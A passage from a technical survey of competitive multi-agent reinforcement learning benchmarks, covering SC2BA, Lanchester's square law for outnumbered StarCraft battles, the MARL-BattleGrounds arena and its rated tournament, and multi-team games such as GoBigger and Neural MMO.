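In SC2BA's mixed mode, the opponents do not change during training. They are one trained model from each of the eight algorithms, plus the built-in AI. The environment picks one at random for each battle, without identifying it to the learning team. Training lasts 2 million steps, on the seven symmetric scenarios and three in which the learning team is outnumbered.

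All algorithms improved more steadily here than in the paired mode, and DOP's average win rate reached about 80%. QTRAN started behind FOP but overtook it. On MMM and 25m, some algorithms, including COMA and IQL, stayed below 40%.

The win rate rises more steadily partly because frozen opponents can't adapt to a new tactic and cancel the gain. Each algorithm also faces the same nine opponents, which makes the scores easier to compare than in the paired mode, where DOP and QMIX each faced opponents that had trained against that algorithm. But because the enemy is fixed again, a team could overfit to the nine models.

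### Are the resulting teams better?

Li and colleagues ran two tests of whether training against varied or learning opponents produces stronger teams. In the first, they trained DOP and QMIX teams either against the built-in AI or in the mixed mode, then tested both against the built-in AI. The mixed-mode teams found winning tactics sooner on 8m, 5m_vs_6m and 10m_vs_11m, but on 8m the teams trained only against the built-in AI finished slightly ahead, with a 100% win rate.

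The built-in AI is one of the nine opponents in the mixed mode, so both kinds of team had faced it in training. The result is still surprising, because the mixed-mode teams met it in only about one battle in nine. Some of the other opponents may have been easier to beat early on, which would have given an untrained team more useful feedback.

The second test is closer to a real contest. For each scenario, Li and colleagues trained all eight algorithms in three ways: in pairs, in the mixed mode, and against the built-in AI. Every team from the first two groups then fought every team from the third. The paired and mixed teams both won more often than the teams trained against the built-in AI, and the paired teams did slightly better than the mixed ones.

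Leroy and colleagues also found in cross-play that script-trained teams were the weakest against other trained teams. Training against a learner seems to prepare a team better for unfamiliar learned opponents than training against one script.

The small lead of paired over mixed training is much weaker evidence, because paired teams train for five times as many steps under the standard settings. However, SC2BA's ready-made models can come from training against the built-in AI, so the mixed-mode teams may have had the advantage of practising against some of the same teams they later met in the test.

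Li and colleagues also recorded the teams' joint actions over 100 battles and grouped similar ones together. The paired and mixed teams used a wider variety of joint actions. This is consistent with their better results but doesn't explain them, since a team acting at random would also show great variety.

### One extra marine

Li and colleagues chose 5m_vs_6m for the paired mode's uneven test. They gave six marines to COMA, the weakest algorithm in the even battles, and five to each opposing algorithm. Nearly all the five-marine teams failed, including DOP. Only QMIX made slight progress towards the end of training.

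Against SMAC's script, a side with the same disadvantage can still win most battles. In *MAGIC*'s experiments, QMIX won 78.5% of battles on 5m_vs_6m and MAPPO won 90.5%. COMA had won only 1% on that map in 2019, when it controlled the five marines.

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published a simple model of such battles in 1916. Stanescu, Barriga and Buro (2015), in *Using Lanchester Attrition Laws for Combat Prediction in StarCraft*, adapted it to predict which army wins a fight. Let A and B be the numbers of living soldiers on each side. Each soldier in army A kills enemies at a rate α, and each soldier in army B at a rate β. Then

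dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA.

Dividing one equation by the other gives αA dA = βB dB, and integrating shows that αA² − βB² stays constant during the battle. An army's strength therefore grows with the square of its numbers, which gives Lanchester's square law its name. If both sides' soldiers are equally effective, the larger army B wins with

√(B₀² − A₀²) survivors,

where A₀ and B₀ are the starting numbers. Six marines beat five with √(36 − 25) = 3.3 left. The extra marine helps twice, since it adds firepower from the start and spreads the enemy's fire over more bodies.

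The law depends on strong assumptions. All soldiers on a side are identical, everyone can shoot at every moment, and each army's firepower falls smoothly as it takes damage. There are no reinforcements, and movement, range and terrain have no effect. The battle continues until everyone in one army is dead.

The formula allows a fraction of a marine to die and ignores the time marines sometimes spend walking or waiting for a clear shot. It still comes close to the volley-by-volley count for SMAX's 5m_vs_6m, in which three of the six marines survived.

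Stanescu and colleagues found that an exponent of about 1.56 fitted simulated battles from the original StarCraft better than an exponent of 2. The table gives figures for both exponents on SMAC's three outnumbered marine maps. SC2BA includes the first two maps but not 27m_vs_30m.

| Battle | Larger army's survivors, square law | Larger army's survivors, exponent 1.56 | Extra effectiveness each marine in the smaller army needs to break even | Smaller army's survivors if the enemy arrives in two groups |
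|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 against 6 | 3.3 of 6 | 2.5 of 6 | 44% | 2.6 of 5 (groups of 3 and 3) |
| 10 against 11 | 4.6 of 11 | 3.1 of 11 | 21% | 6.2 of 10 (6 and 5) |
| 27 against 30 | 13.1 of 30 | 9.0 of 30 | 23% | 16.7 of 27 (15 and 15) |

*The last two columns use the square law. In the last, the smaller army destroys one group before the next arrives.*

### Why the script loses and COMA doesn't

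The last two columns show that to win, a smaller army must either fight much more effectively per marine or attack the enemy's forces while they are split up, and a weak script allows both.

Six marines can lose to five through poor targeting alone. Suppose that eight hits kill a marine, and that the six spread their shots evenly over all five enemies while the five concentrate their fire without wasting a shot. After eight volleys, the five have killed all but one of the six and are all still alive, though badly hurt. They kill the last marine on the tenth volley and finish with four survivors, each of whom would die from one more hit. SMAC's script doesn't aim this badly, but a team that learns how the script picks targets can make it waste some of its fire.

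Older experiments show how large these effects can be. Usunier, Synnaeve and colleagues (2016), in *Episodic Exploration for Deep Deterministic Policies*, set 15 marines against 16 in the original StarCraft, with the built-in AI attacking from the side with 16. They tried several simple rules for the defenders over 1,000 battles each:

| How the 15 defenders chose targets | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
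| Random enemy, kept until it died | 0 |
| Weakest enemy | 10 |
| Weakest enemy, avoiding overkill | 68 |
| Closest enemy | 81 |
| No orders, so the built-in AI controlled them | 81 |

In the last row, the same AI controlled both armies, and the smaller one still won four battles out of five. The square law predicts that the 16 attackers would win with 5.6 survivors. Usunier and colleagues expected defending to be easier because the enemy has to walk towards the defenders. The attackers probably came into range a few at a time, as in the last column of the earlier table. If 16 marines arrive in two groups of eight, the law predicts that the 15 defenders would win with almost ten survivors.

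A learning opponent corrects these weaknesses. If its marines arrive in a straggling line and die one by one, it loses reward, and training pushes it to change. It doesn't have to become excellent to win. On 5m_vs_6m, by the square law, COMA's six marines beat the enemy's five unless each enemy marine is more than 44% more effective than each of COMA's.

COMA's poor record in even battles doesn't contradict this, because a small advantage can produce the same win rate in those battles as a large one. Suppose that DOP's marines were 10% more effective than COMA's. With five marines on each side, DOP would win with about 1.5 left, and it would win nearly every time if luck played little part. If COMA had a sixth marine, COMA would win with 2.9 left.

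Battles between teams of unequal size could measure how large the advantage is, but adding one marine to a team of five gives a crude measurement. In a battle of 25 against 26, the smaller team would need an advantage of only 8% per marine to make the fight even.

Li and colleagues conclude that current algorithms are too sensitive to small changes in army size and need new reward designs. However, they justify their fairness rule of equal forces by saying that nine marines can't beat ten in StarCraft II. The results of Usunier and colleagues show that this isn't always true, but it is roughly what the square law predicts between equally skilled teams. So when five marines lose to six that also learn, the algorithm hasn't necessarily failed, and no reward design can guarantee both sides a good chance of winning.

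The results in the mixed mode fit this explanation. No algorithm won more than half its battles on 5m_vs_6m, but the algorithms did better on 10m_vs_11m, where the smaller army needs an advantage only half as large. Samvelyan and colleagues wrote that 5m_vs_6m requires precise control to win consistently. That is a fair description of battles against their script, but precise control would not be enough to win consistently against six marines controlled just as precisely.

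### Rankings that depend on who takes part

Even in fair battles, an algorithm's average win rate depends on which opponents it faces. Suppose that A beats B in 70% of their battles, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. Each algorithm averages 50% against the other two, although none of the three matches is even. Someone who saw only the first two results would wrongly expect A to beat C.

The averages change if we add a near-copy of B, which wins half its battles against B and gets the same results as B against the others. A's average rises to 57%, because A now has two opponents it usually beats, and C's falls to 43%. A now ranks above C, although C still wins 70% of the battles between them.

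SC2BA's pool has this kind of imbalance, since five of its eight algorithms learn Q-values and three of those, VDN, QMIX and QPLEX, are closely related. If an algorithm happens to do well against these related algorithms, that strength counts several times in its overall average. The averages also can't show whether any cycles occurred, so readers have to check the pairwise results, which Li and colleagues put in a supplement.

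MAPPO and IPPO are missing from the pool, although both had been standard baselines on SMAC for years. In the *MAGIC* experiments, MAPPO beat QMIX on all six maps in the main comparison, by 2 to 13 percentage points. Zhao and Xie also found MAPPO and IPPO competitive on most of their SMAC and SMACv2 tasks. These results come from battles against scripts, so they don't show how either algorithm would do against a learning opponent. But they make it hard to generalize DOP's lead beyond the eight algorithms in the pool.

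Omitting MAPPO and IPPO also weakens SC2BA's finding that policy-based methods are unstable, because that finding comes from tests of COMA, DOP and FOP. MAPPO and IPPO limit how much each update can change the policy, which might stabilize a team's learning when its opponent keeps changing, or might make the team adapt too slowly.

Adding both algorithms to the paired mode would raise the number of pairings from 36 to 55, require 665 more training runs, and change every algorithm's average. Testing them in the mixed mode would take only 100 runs, each a fifth as long, and existing scores would not change if the nine frozen opponents stayed the same.

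## MARL-BattleGrounds: distinct classes, a points race and a rated tournament

In MARL-BattleGrounds, which Hawili and colleagues presented in October 2026, two teams race to 20 points and dead agents return within a few steps. In most of the battles described so far, a dead unit stays dead, so a team that loses its first marine is outnumbered and usually falls further behind. The game is inspired by the arena fights of World of Warcraft. Like SMAX, it has its own engine written in JAX, and either side can learn.

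### From the spawn pads to 20 points

Two teams of five start at opposite ends of an arena 20 map units long and 10 wide, which contains up to 32 pillars and walls. In each time step, or tick, all ten agents act at once. Each agent picks a move (nine options), a target (nobody, one of five teammates or one of five enemies) and whether to use its strongest ability, called its Ultimate. That makes 9 × 11 × 2 = 198 combinations before the action mask removes illegal ones.

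Abilities take effect before movement. The engine adds up each tick's damage and healing before checking for deaths, so a heal can save an agent from an otherwise fatal blow.

Most agents have a sight range of 6, and obstacles block their view. Teammates share what they see, so a Mage may know about an enemy behind a wall because its Hunter has spotted it, but the Mage can't attack until it has its own clear line of sight. This sharing makes teamwork easier than on SMACv2's EPO maps, where only one agent may be able to see a given enemy.

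Each kill is worth one point. Dead agents return in waves every five ticks, so a kill gives a team only a brief advantage in numbers. A team normally needs many such advantages to win, so a single lucky exchange probably matters less.

### Five classes that need one another

In the official game, each team has one agent of each class. An agent can use its Basic ability every tick, but its Ultimate takes 30 ticks to recharge.

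| Class | Health | Basic ability (range) | Passive effect | Ultimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mage | 80 | 13 damage (3) | Raises damage by 15% for itself and teammates within 2 units | Raises its own damage by 50% for 5 ticks |
| Warrior | 200 | 8 damage (1.5) | Cuts damage taken by 15% for itself and teammates within 2 units | Rushes to an enemy, deals 20 damage, stuns it for 1 tick and slows it |
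| Hunter | 100 | 6 damage and a slight slow (3.5) | Has a sight range of 6.5 | Deals 10 damage and stuns an enemy for 4 ticks, but later damage ends the stun |
| Rogue | 100 | 12 damage (1.5) | Moves 30% faster | Deals 36 damage, stuns for 1 tick, slows, and halves the target's healing for 4 ticks |
| Priest | 100 | Heals 8 (3) | Its heals protect against strong slows for 1 tick | Heals one teammate, or itself, by 200 |

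Suppose four agents attack the enemy Mage while standing close to their own Mage. They deal (13 + 8 + 6 + 12) × 1.15 = 44.9 damage per tick, and their target dies on the second tick. If the target is within 2 units of its own Warrior, the damage falls to 38.1 per tick, so the target survives the second tick with about 4 health and its team has one more tick to save it.

The Hunter's Freezing Trap stuns an enemy for four ticks, but damage from anyone ends the stun early. Focusing fire on that enemy, the easiest target on the field, is therefore a mistake. The team can fight five against four only while all the Hunter's teammates leave it alone. Credit assignment is hard here because agents help the team by not attacking the trapped enemy.

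*MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for learning a series of tasks, describes SMAX's units as differing in health, range and movement. Replacing one of these units with another changes how well an army moves and shoots, while removing the Priest from a MARL-BattleGrounds team takes away all its healing during combat. SMAC also had a few units with special abilities, such as the Medivac, but most of its scenarios don't include them.

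Giving both teams the same five classes also keeps the win rate meaningful. *MEAL* draws both SMAX armies at random. With five units a side, this allows about 60 million match-ups, many of them so uneven that *MEAL* uses the share of enemy units killed instead of the win rate.

### Why hiding doesn't win

In a points race, a team might try to win by avoiding fights, for example by staying close to where its dead teammates return. The rules discourage this by giving the enemy two points instead of one for each death in the team's Red Zone, the area within 5 units of its own end of the map. A team that fights only from there needs more than two kills per death to get ahead.

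If neither team has won after 300 ticks, the game is a draw, even at 19 points to 3, so a team can't win by taking an early lead and then avoiding the enemy. The game is also a draw if both teams reach 20 points in the same tick with equal scores. For three ticks after returning to the game, an agent has a shield, and enemies can't see or target it. This stops teams from waiting beside the enemy's starting positions to kill agents as they return.

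The draw rule leaves one way to benefit from hiding. A team that trails 5–19 with 60 ticks left will probably lose and get a reward of −1 if it fights, but it gets 0 if it avoids the enemy until time runs out. SC2BA removes this incentive by penalising both teams for a draw. Hawili and colleagues kept the game zero-sum, so the weaker team still has a reason to stall outside its Red Zone.

### What the training reward paid for

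To give their learning agents more feedback than the sparse official reward, Hawili and colleagues added a shaped reward during training:

- +0.05 for each agent that helped with a kill, and 0.10 more if the enemy died in its own Red Zone;
- +0.001 for each point of damage, or of healing that restored missing health;
- +0.001 to every agent, per tick, for each teammate within the Priest's healing range;
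- −0.05 to every agent for each death on the team, and 0.10 more if it happened in the team's Red Zone;
- −0.002 per tick for an agent standing in its own Red Zone.

The designers settled on these reward terms after studying detailed records of how trained teams played. Without the Red Zone terms, teams learned to hide at home, apparently despite the double points for deaths there. An earlier version also rewarded the Priest for all healing, and most of its heals went to teammates at full health. Win rates would not have shown either habit, because a team can win while its Priest wastes most of its heals.

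These small rewards add up over a long game. An agent that helps with 20 kills earns 20 × 0.05 = 1, as much as it gets for winning. If all four teammates stay near the Priest for 250 ticks, every agent earns 4 × 250 × 0.001 = 1. The agents therefore have a strong incentive to stay close together whether or not it helps them win.

The reward also encourages a Hunter's teammates to break its trap. A Mage that hits a trapped enemy immediately earns at least 0.013 but sets the enemy free. It is rewarded for holding its fire only if that leads to more kills, fewer deaths or a win later.

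### Season 0

The first tournament, Season 0, had nine entrants. Six were learned teams: IPPO and MAPPO, each with and without a recurrent network for memory, QMIX with memory, and PQN-VDN, a Q-learning method that adds up the agents' values as VDN does. The other three were scripted opponents, TDM-Alpha, TDM-Beta and TDM-Gamma. Hawili and colleagues designed the maps, wrote the scripts, trained the learned teams and ran the games themselves. Outside teams can enter from January 2027, and each must train within 255 million game steps and eight hours on one graphics card.

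Agents trained on 42 maps, and four others were used to choose settings and saved policies. The tournament used five more that no learned team had trained on. Each pair of entrants played 200 games, 40 per map, and swapped ends between paired games so that neither gained from its starting position. All 7,200 games took about eight minutes.

Recurrent IPPO came first with an Elo rating of 1,441. Ratings average 1,200, so it should win about 80% of its decisive games against an average team. All six learned teams finished above the three scripts.

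After 40 million steps, every learned team still lost to the hand-written scripts, by an average of 1.7 to 12.5 points per game. By 250 million steps, recurrent IPPO won 579 of its 600 games against them. It was also the only learned team still clearly improving, so more training could have increased its lead. A comparison that stopped at 40 million steps would have made the learned teams look much weaker than the scripts.

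Hawili and colleagues give every rating a 95% interval, which estimates how much the rating would change if the same saved policies played again. The intervals don't account for variation between training runs. Only one run per method entered the tournament, and for five of the six methods it was the best run from an earlier search. Season 0 is therefore good evidence that this IPPO team beat the others, but much weaker evidence that IPPO is a better algorithm than MAPPO.

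In a separate set of 200 games per opponent, the winner, recurrent IPPO, beat the runner-up, PQN-VDN, by an average of 3.2 points per game but beat third-placed recurrent MAPPO by only 0.6. A single rating for each team can't show that MAPPO was the harder opponent for IPPO. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives a more extreme example, in which one agent beats both its rivals most of the time but gets the same Elo rating as a rival that beats only one.

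Ratings from different months won't be directly comparable either. After Season 0, a new entrant replaces the lowest-rated of the nine if it earns a higher rating, and the average stays at 1,200. Suppose three scripts rated 1,000 leave and three teams rated 1,300 join. The average strength rises by 100 points, so the same IPPO policy's rating would fall by 100 points to 1,341, although its play hasn't changed.

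### Two hundred games or ten

The game's rules involve no chance, so the same start and the same actions always produce the same result, and any variation has to come from the agents. The four IPPO and MAPPO teams choose their actions at random from learned probabilities. According to Hawili and colleagues, the other five entrants never choose at random, so their games against one another don't depend on the random seed.

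This makes the sample smaller than it looks. Any two of these five teams can play only ten different games, one from each end of five maps, so their 200 tournament games must repeat each of those ten 20 times. The five teams form ten pairings, so 2,000 of the 7,200 games include at most 100 different ones. More repeats would produce the same results, and they don't widen the rating intervals. Small random changes to the starting positions, or more maps, would better show how reliably one of these teams beats another.

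### Eight nearly lost positions

MARL-BattleGrounds also has eight endgame scenarios, which resemble chess problems. Each starts in the middle of a fight, and the team has five to ten ticks to win. One of two scripts, TDM-Alpha or TDM-Beta, controls the enemy. For each scenario, the designers found at least one winning sequence of three to eight ticks and checked it against the live script.

In Scenario 6, the team trails 17–19 with five ticks left. Its Mage, Hunter and Priest face a Mage, a Warrior and a Rogue, and its Priest has 1 health. The winning plan goes as follows:

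1. The Hunter traps the enemy Rogue and then stops shooting at it.
2. The Priest spends every heal on the Hunter, which acts as bait for the enemy Warrior.
3. The Mage raises its damage with its Ultimate on the first tick, then kills the enemy Mage and the trapped Rogue.
4. The enemy Warrior charges, and the Mage finishes it off.

Each of the nine entrants played every scenario 256 times without having trained on any of them. Together they won 23 of 18,432 games, or 0.12%. A team that picked random legal actions won two of 2,048, or 0.10%. All 23 wins came in the first three scenarios, and no entrant did significantly better than random play in any scenario.

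The four IPPO and MAPPO teams account for all 23 wins. The other five entrants don't vary their actions, and neither do the scripts, so each of those five in effect repeated a single game 256 times in each scenario. Counting only the IPPO and MAPPO teams, the result is 23 wins in 8,192 games, or 0.28%. The IPPO team without memory won 11 of its 2,048 games, compared with two for random play. That difference would be significant on its own (p ≈ 0.02) but not after correcting for nine comparisons, and a win rate of 0.5% is a failure either way.

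Most defeats were immediate. In five of the scenarios, 12,767 of 12,793 losses came within two ticks, because the enemy needed only one more kill to win and had a badly wounded member of the losing team within reach. In Scenario 6, the victim was nearly always the Hunter, which starts with 7 health next to the enemy Rogue.

### How a strong team can fail every problem

Recurrent IPPO won 96.5% of its full games against the three scripts, including the two that beat it in the scenarios. These results are compatible because full games and scenarios measure different things.

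In a full game, a death usually sets a team back one point out of 20, and the dead agent returns within five ticks. A team can do well by winning slightly more fights than it loses. But in most of the scenarios one death ends the game, so a habit that does little harm over 200 ticks loses the game the first time it gets an agent killed.

The rating also can't show weaknesses that all the entrants share. If none of the nine teams can set up a trap and hold its fire, no team loses rating points for lacking that skill.

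Chess programs show a similar gap. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (*Diversifying AI*, 2023) tested AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by self-play, on two sets of positions chosen to confuse computers. It solved 12% of one set and 4% of the other. When they let it start training games from these positions, without showing it the solutions, it solved 76% and 96%. Its original training games had evidently never taught it to handle such positions, although it could learn to.

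The same might be true of the MARL-BattleGrounds teams. Researchers could test this by starting some training games from other nearly lost positions and keeping the eight scenarios for the final test. They would need a wide variety of positions, because when Zahavy and colleagues trained AlphaZero on one puzzle position and tested it on another, it solved only 12%.

The scenarios are also much stricter than a full game. Scenario 6 requires 15 decisions, from three agents acting for five ticks. If every decision had to be right, a team that chose correctly 80% of the time would win only 3.5% of its games, and one at 60% would win about one in 2,100. A score near zero therefore can't distinguish a team that has learned most of the plan from one that has learned none of it. Hawili and colleagues write that a failed scenario points to a missing skill, but each scenario tests four to eight skills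 at once, so a failure doesn't show which one is missing.

### What stops memorised play

SMAC's nearly deterministic battles let agents win by following a fixed list of orders. MARL-BattleGrounds is fully deterministic, so something other than randomness has to prevent this.

The held-out maps are the main protection against memorised play. A route memorised on a training map will run into walls on a test map. Opponents that choose some actions at random also disrupt memorised play, because a fixed sequence of actions soon stops fitting the situation. When neither team randomises its actions, the ban on training with the test maps is the only safeguard.

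The ban will be harder to enforce over time. The maintainers run every training script themselves and plan to audit the results, so they can detect a script that opens the test maps. But they will publish results on the same five maps every month, and researchers will build on the methods that did well. After many seasons, the winning methods may suit those five maps particularly well, even if nobody breaks a rule.

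The eight scenarios are less protected against overfitting, because their starting positions and enemy scripts are fixed and the project's website shows a step-by-step solution to each. A program that replayed these solutions would win every scenario without observing anything. A scenario score is therefore meaningful only if the team was neither trained on the scenarios nor selected using them.

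Researchers who use Atari games faced the same problem. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested a program called the Brute, which searches for a good sequence of actions and repeats it. On Asterix, the Brute scored 6,909 and DQN, a standard learning algorithm, scored 3,501. When they made the game repeat the previous action 25% of the time, whatever the player chose, the Brute's score fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. They also warn that random starting positions alone don't prevent memorised play, because everything after the start is still predictable.

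Repeated actions would be a useful extra test for MARL-BattleGrounds, but they would also change the game. For example, a Mage that accidentally repeated its attack could free an enemy from the Hunter's trap. It would interfere less with the game to train an open-loop team, as Ellis and colleagues did for SMAC, and measure how often it wins on the test maps.

### Nine teams and 138 metrics

MARL-BattleGrounds can record 11,192 numbers per game, and 81% of them describe who did what to whom, such as how much the Priest healed the Rogue. If researchers tested each number for a link with winning at the usual 5% level, they would expect about 560 false positives if no links existed.

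Hawili and colleagues limited their search to 138 measures of the whole team's play. For each measure, they calculated ρ, its rank correlation with Elo across the nine entrants. ρ is +1 if the measure always rises with Elo and −1 if it always falls. After they corrected for running 138 tests, one correlation remained statistically significant. Stronger teams tended to make a smaller share of their kills with help from the Warrior's Ultimate (ρ = −0.95). That share was 14% for the scripts and 3 to 4% for the learned teams.

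This result may reflect the scripts more than good teamwork. The three scripts are the three lowest-rated entrants, so any habit that sets them apart will appear to be related to strength. If a measure is highest for the three scripts and unrelated to rating among the six learned teams, its correlation with rating across all nine will still average about −0.68. The designers could have given the scripts this habit without it causing their losses.

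The other trends are suggestive, and Hawili and colleagues call them exploratory. Stronger teams stood closer together (ρ = −0.90 for the distance between teammates) and wasted less of their healing (ρ = +0.90 for the useful share). But training rewarded all six learned teams, and not the scripts, for staying near the Priest and for useful healing, so these correlations may partly reflect the training reward. Rating had almost no correlation with kills per tick (ρ = +0.02) but a strong negative correlation with deaths (ρ = −0.83), so the stronger teams seem to have won mainly by staying alive.

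The metrics have been most useful where researchers could act on them. Records of wasted healing, for example, led researchers to make a specific change to the reward. The correlations have not been tested yet, but new tournaments will test them. Researchers can record a prediction now that stronger teams will stand closer together, then check it on entrants trained with different rewards. Without predictions recorded in advance, a team with a new method could nearly always find a few favorable numbers among the 11,192.

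### Strangers on the winning team

Hawili and colleagues tested recurrent IPPO with unfamiliar teammates by replacing one of its five agents at a time with an agent of the same class from another learned team. Trying every class from each of the other five teams gave 25 mixed teams, and each played 200 games against every entrant. Of the 25 replacements, 24 made the team worse by between 0.8 and 7.2 points per game. Recurrent IPPO had won the tournament, but with four of the replacements it lost more games than it won.

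| Source of the replacement | Average cost, points per game | Extra distance from teammates, map units |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO with memory | 1.2 | −0.1 |
| QMIX | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| IPPO without memory | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| MAPPO without memory | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| PQN-VDN | 4.1 | 1.4 |

*Costs are averages over the five classes and nine opponents. The last column compares the replacement's distance from its new teammates with the same class's distance in its original team.*

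PQN-VDN finished second in the tournament, yet its agents were among the worst replacements. They stayed closer together than any other team's agents in Season 0, but they didn't stay close to IPPO's agents. The other four agents hardly adjusted, staying within about 0.1 units of their usual positions. Distance matters because the Mage's and Warrior's passive effects reach only 2 units and the Priest's ordinary heal only 3.

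A high rating is therefore weak evidence that an agent works well with unfamiliar teammates. The experiment covers one host team and one training run per method, so the ranking of the replacements could change with new runs. The general drop in performance when teammates are replaced is much better established, since it appeared in nearly every combination.

### A language model and an expert

Hawili and colleagues also let a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, control a team. Each agent received a text description of what it could see and replied with an action. The model had no memory of earlier ticks and ran without step-by-step reasoning. It played 90 games against the nine entrants, drawing 13 and losing 77. Although 99.97% of its replies were legal, about 95% of the legal replies chose no attack, and it made five kills in the 90 games.

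The 13 draws show how much a team can gain from the draw rule without fighting. Each counted as 0 on the official reward, the same as a hard-fought game that ended level. The model probably wasn't stalling on purpose, but a team that learned to avoid fights could collect draws in the same way. The result is weak evidence about larger models, or about this one with memory and reasoning.

The human tests are smaller still. The only player was the project's lead game developer, who designed the game and has more than 20 years of experience with similar ones. Controlling all five agents, the developer won all three games against recurrent IPPO, by 21–4, 20–8 and 21–1. A player only as good as recurrent IPPO would win all three one time in eight. The margins are stronger evidence, because the developer won two of the games by more than 14 points, which no other entrant had done against recurrent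 IPPO in 960 games on the same maps.

The developer and IPPO used their Ultimates differently. The developer's Mage used its damage boost 15 times, 14 of them with an enemy in reach, while IPPO's Mage used it 16 times, never with one in reach. IPPO, the top-rated team, had apparently not learned what one of its five Ultimates was for, which makes its failure in Scenario 6 less surprising. The developer also used 89% of Ultimates within four ticks of a teammate's, compared with 57% for IPPO and about 60% expected from random timing.

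The contest was uneven because the developer could think for as long as necessary before each tick and chose the actions of all five agents, while each IPPO agent decided separately. Testing a single learned controller for the whole team would show how much of the gap comes from having one decision-maker.

The developer played three more games against PQN-VDN, controlling only the Mage, with four IPPO agents as teammates. The team won two, and all three scores were within IPPO's normal range. But the developer rated the team's fluency, trustworthiness and predictability at 1 out of 7, and reported a much higher workload than when playing against IPPO.

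## Games with three or more teams

The battles described so far each had two teams. With a third team, each team must also decide which rival to attack first.

Suppose three teams of five equally skilled marines stand within range of one another. Each team picks one rival, shoots at it until all its marines are dead, then turns on the other. If A and B both pick C, and C picks A, Lanchester's square law predicts the result. A and B start with ten marines against C's five, so (A + B)² − C² stays at 100 − 25 = 75 until C's last marine dies. A and B then have √75 ≈ 8.7 marines left. C shot only at A, so A has 3.7 marines and B still has 5, and B beats A with 3.4 survivors. C couldn't win, but its choice of target decided which rival did, because A would have won if C had shot at B.

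If all three teams pick at random which opponent to attack first, there are eight equally likely combinations. In two of them the teams shoot in a circle, all three shrink at the same rate, and nobody wins. In the other six, exactly one team is not being shot at, and it wins. Each team therefore wins 25% of the battles. If A and B agree to attack C first, they win 50% each and C wins none, even though C still picks at random.

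The agreement is fragile because A gains by breaking it. If A secretly shoots at B while B keeps shooting at C, A still wins half the battles, and the other half, which it would have lost under the agreement, have no winner.

### Rewards, guarantees and rankings

In a zero-sum game between two teams, A's reward determines B's, because r_B = −r_A. With three teams, A's reward determines only the sum of the other two, r_B + r_C = −r_A. Suppose the winner gets +2 and each loser gets −1. If A and B attack C, and C will lose whichever team it shoots, its reward gives it no reason to prefer either target, even though its choice decides which of them gets +2 and which gets −1.

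A two-team zero-sum game also has a value, the average reward that a team can guarantee itself against any opponent. In an even game that value is zero, so a good policy can average at least zero against any opponent. In the three-team example, the other two teams can always attack together, so no team can guarantee itself more than the reward for a defeat. Nash equilibrium doesn't determine which team wins either. If a battle without a winner gives every team the same reward as a defeat, the six combinations of targets that produce a winner, two for each team, are all equilibria, because no team can do better by changing only its own target.

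Pairwise win rates can even rank teams in the wrong order. If C has a sixth marine, it beats A or B alone with 3.3 marines left, so it wins all its two-team battles. But A and B then have a good reason to attack C first, since each would lose to it alone. If they do, they eliminate C with √(100 − 36) = 8 marines left between them, and C finishes last despite having the best pairwise record.

### GoBigger: growing by eating the others

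*GoBigger* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2023) is a benchmark based on the rules of the online game Agar.io, in which players steer balls around a map and grow by absorbing food and smaller balls. Its standard match has four teams of three players on a map of 128 by 128 units and lasts 12 minutes. Other ready-made versions range from a single player to six teams of four.

One ball can absorb another if its score is more than 1.3 times the other's. A player can split a ball in two, up to 16 balls, or eject a small "spore" worth 1,400 points, which a teammate can eat. Each player sees a rectangle at least 36 units on a side, which widens as the player's balls spread out. Players see the position, score, owner and team of every ball in their rectangle. All players also see a leaderboard with each team's total score.

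In GoBigger, the team with the highest total score at the end wins, but the default reward is the change in each player's own score, so a move that helps the team can lower a player's reward. For example, a player whose ball has 9,000 points needs more than 9,750 to absorb a nearby enemy ball with 7,500. If a teammate ejects a 1,400-point spore and the player eats it, the player's ball reaches 10,400 and can absorb the enemy ball. The team gains 7,500 points, but the teammate's reward is −1,400. Giving every player the sum of the team's rewards would remove this penalty for helping.

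Even a shared reward would not help a team choose which rival to attack. Suppose B leads with 50,000 points, C has 45,000 and A has 40,000. If A takes 7,500 points from B, A moves into first place. If A takes them from C, A finishes second behind B. A's reward is the same in both cases. The reward also isn't zero-sum, because a team can gain points by eating food, which takes none from its rivals.

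Zhang and colleagues tested several algorithms and found that cooperation within a team can improve performance greatly. Later researchers have not always used more than two teams. *LightZero* (2023), a benchmark of planning algorithms, ran GoBigger with two teams of two. GoBigger's slow speed is another obstacle. *The Cell Must Go On* (2025) measured 205 frames per second for GoBigger and 4,212 for its own version of Agar.io with the same kind of observations. If GoBigger ran at that speed with 12 players, a standard match of 14,400 frames would take 70 seconds, and 1,000 matches in a row would take almost 20 hours.

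### Neural MMO: sixteen teams in one world

Neural MMO is a simulated world modelled on massively multiplayer online games. Agents gather food and water, collect equipment, and fight one another and scripted characters. *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2021) listed cooperation among many teams as an open problem, and two competitions in 2022 addressed it. *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the first, held at the IJCAI conference, and *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) describes the second. *Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents* (Choe, Sullivan and Suárez, 2024) later added a set of smaller games called Meta MMO.

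| Setting | Teams | How a team wins |
|---|---|---|
| IJCAI 2022 | 16 of 8 | Most points from four tasks after 1,024 steps |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 16 of 8 | Most points for surviving longer than other teams and for kills |
| Meta MMO, Team Battle | 16 of 8 | Last team standing |
| Meta MMO, Sandwich | 8 of 16 | Defeats all other teams and survives at least 500 steps |
| Meta MMO, King of the Hill | Several of 8 | Holds the centre tile for a set time; otherwise nobody wins |

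In both competitions, one policy received the observations of all eight teammates and could control them together. This is easier than SMAC, where each agent acts on its own view. Choe and colleagues used separate agents with local observations, as in SMAC, and added labels showing which team each visible agent belongs to. The labels improved coordination. Each agent receives an individual reward plus a reward for the team's task.

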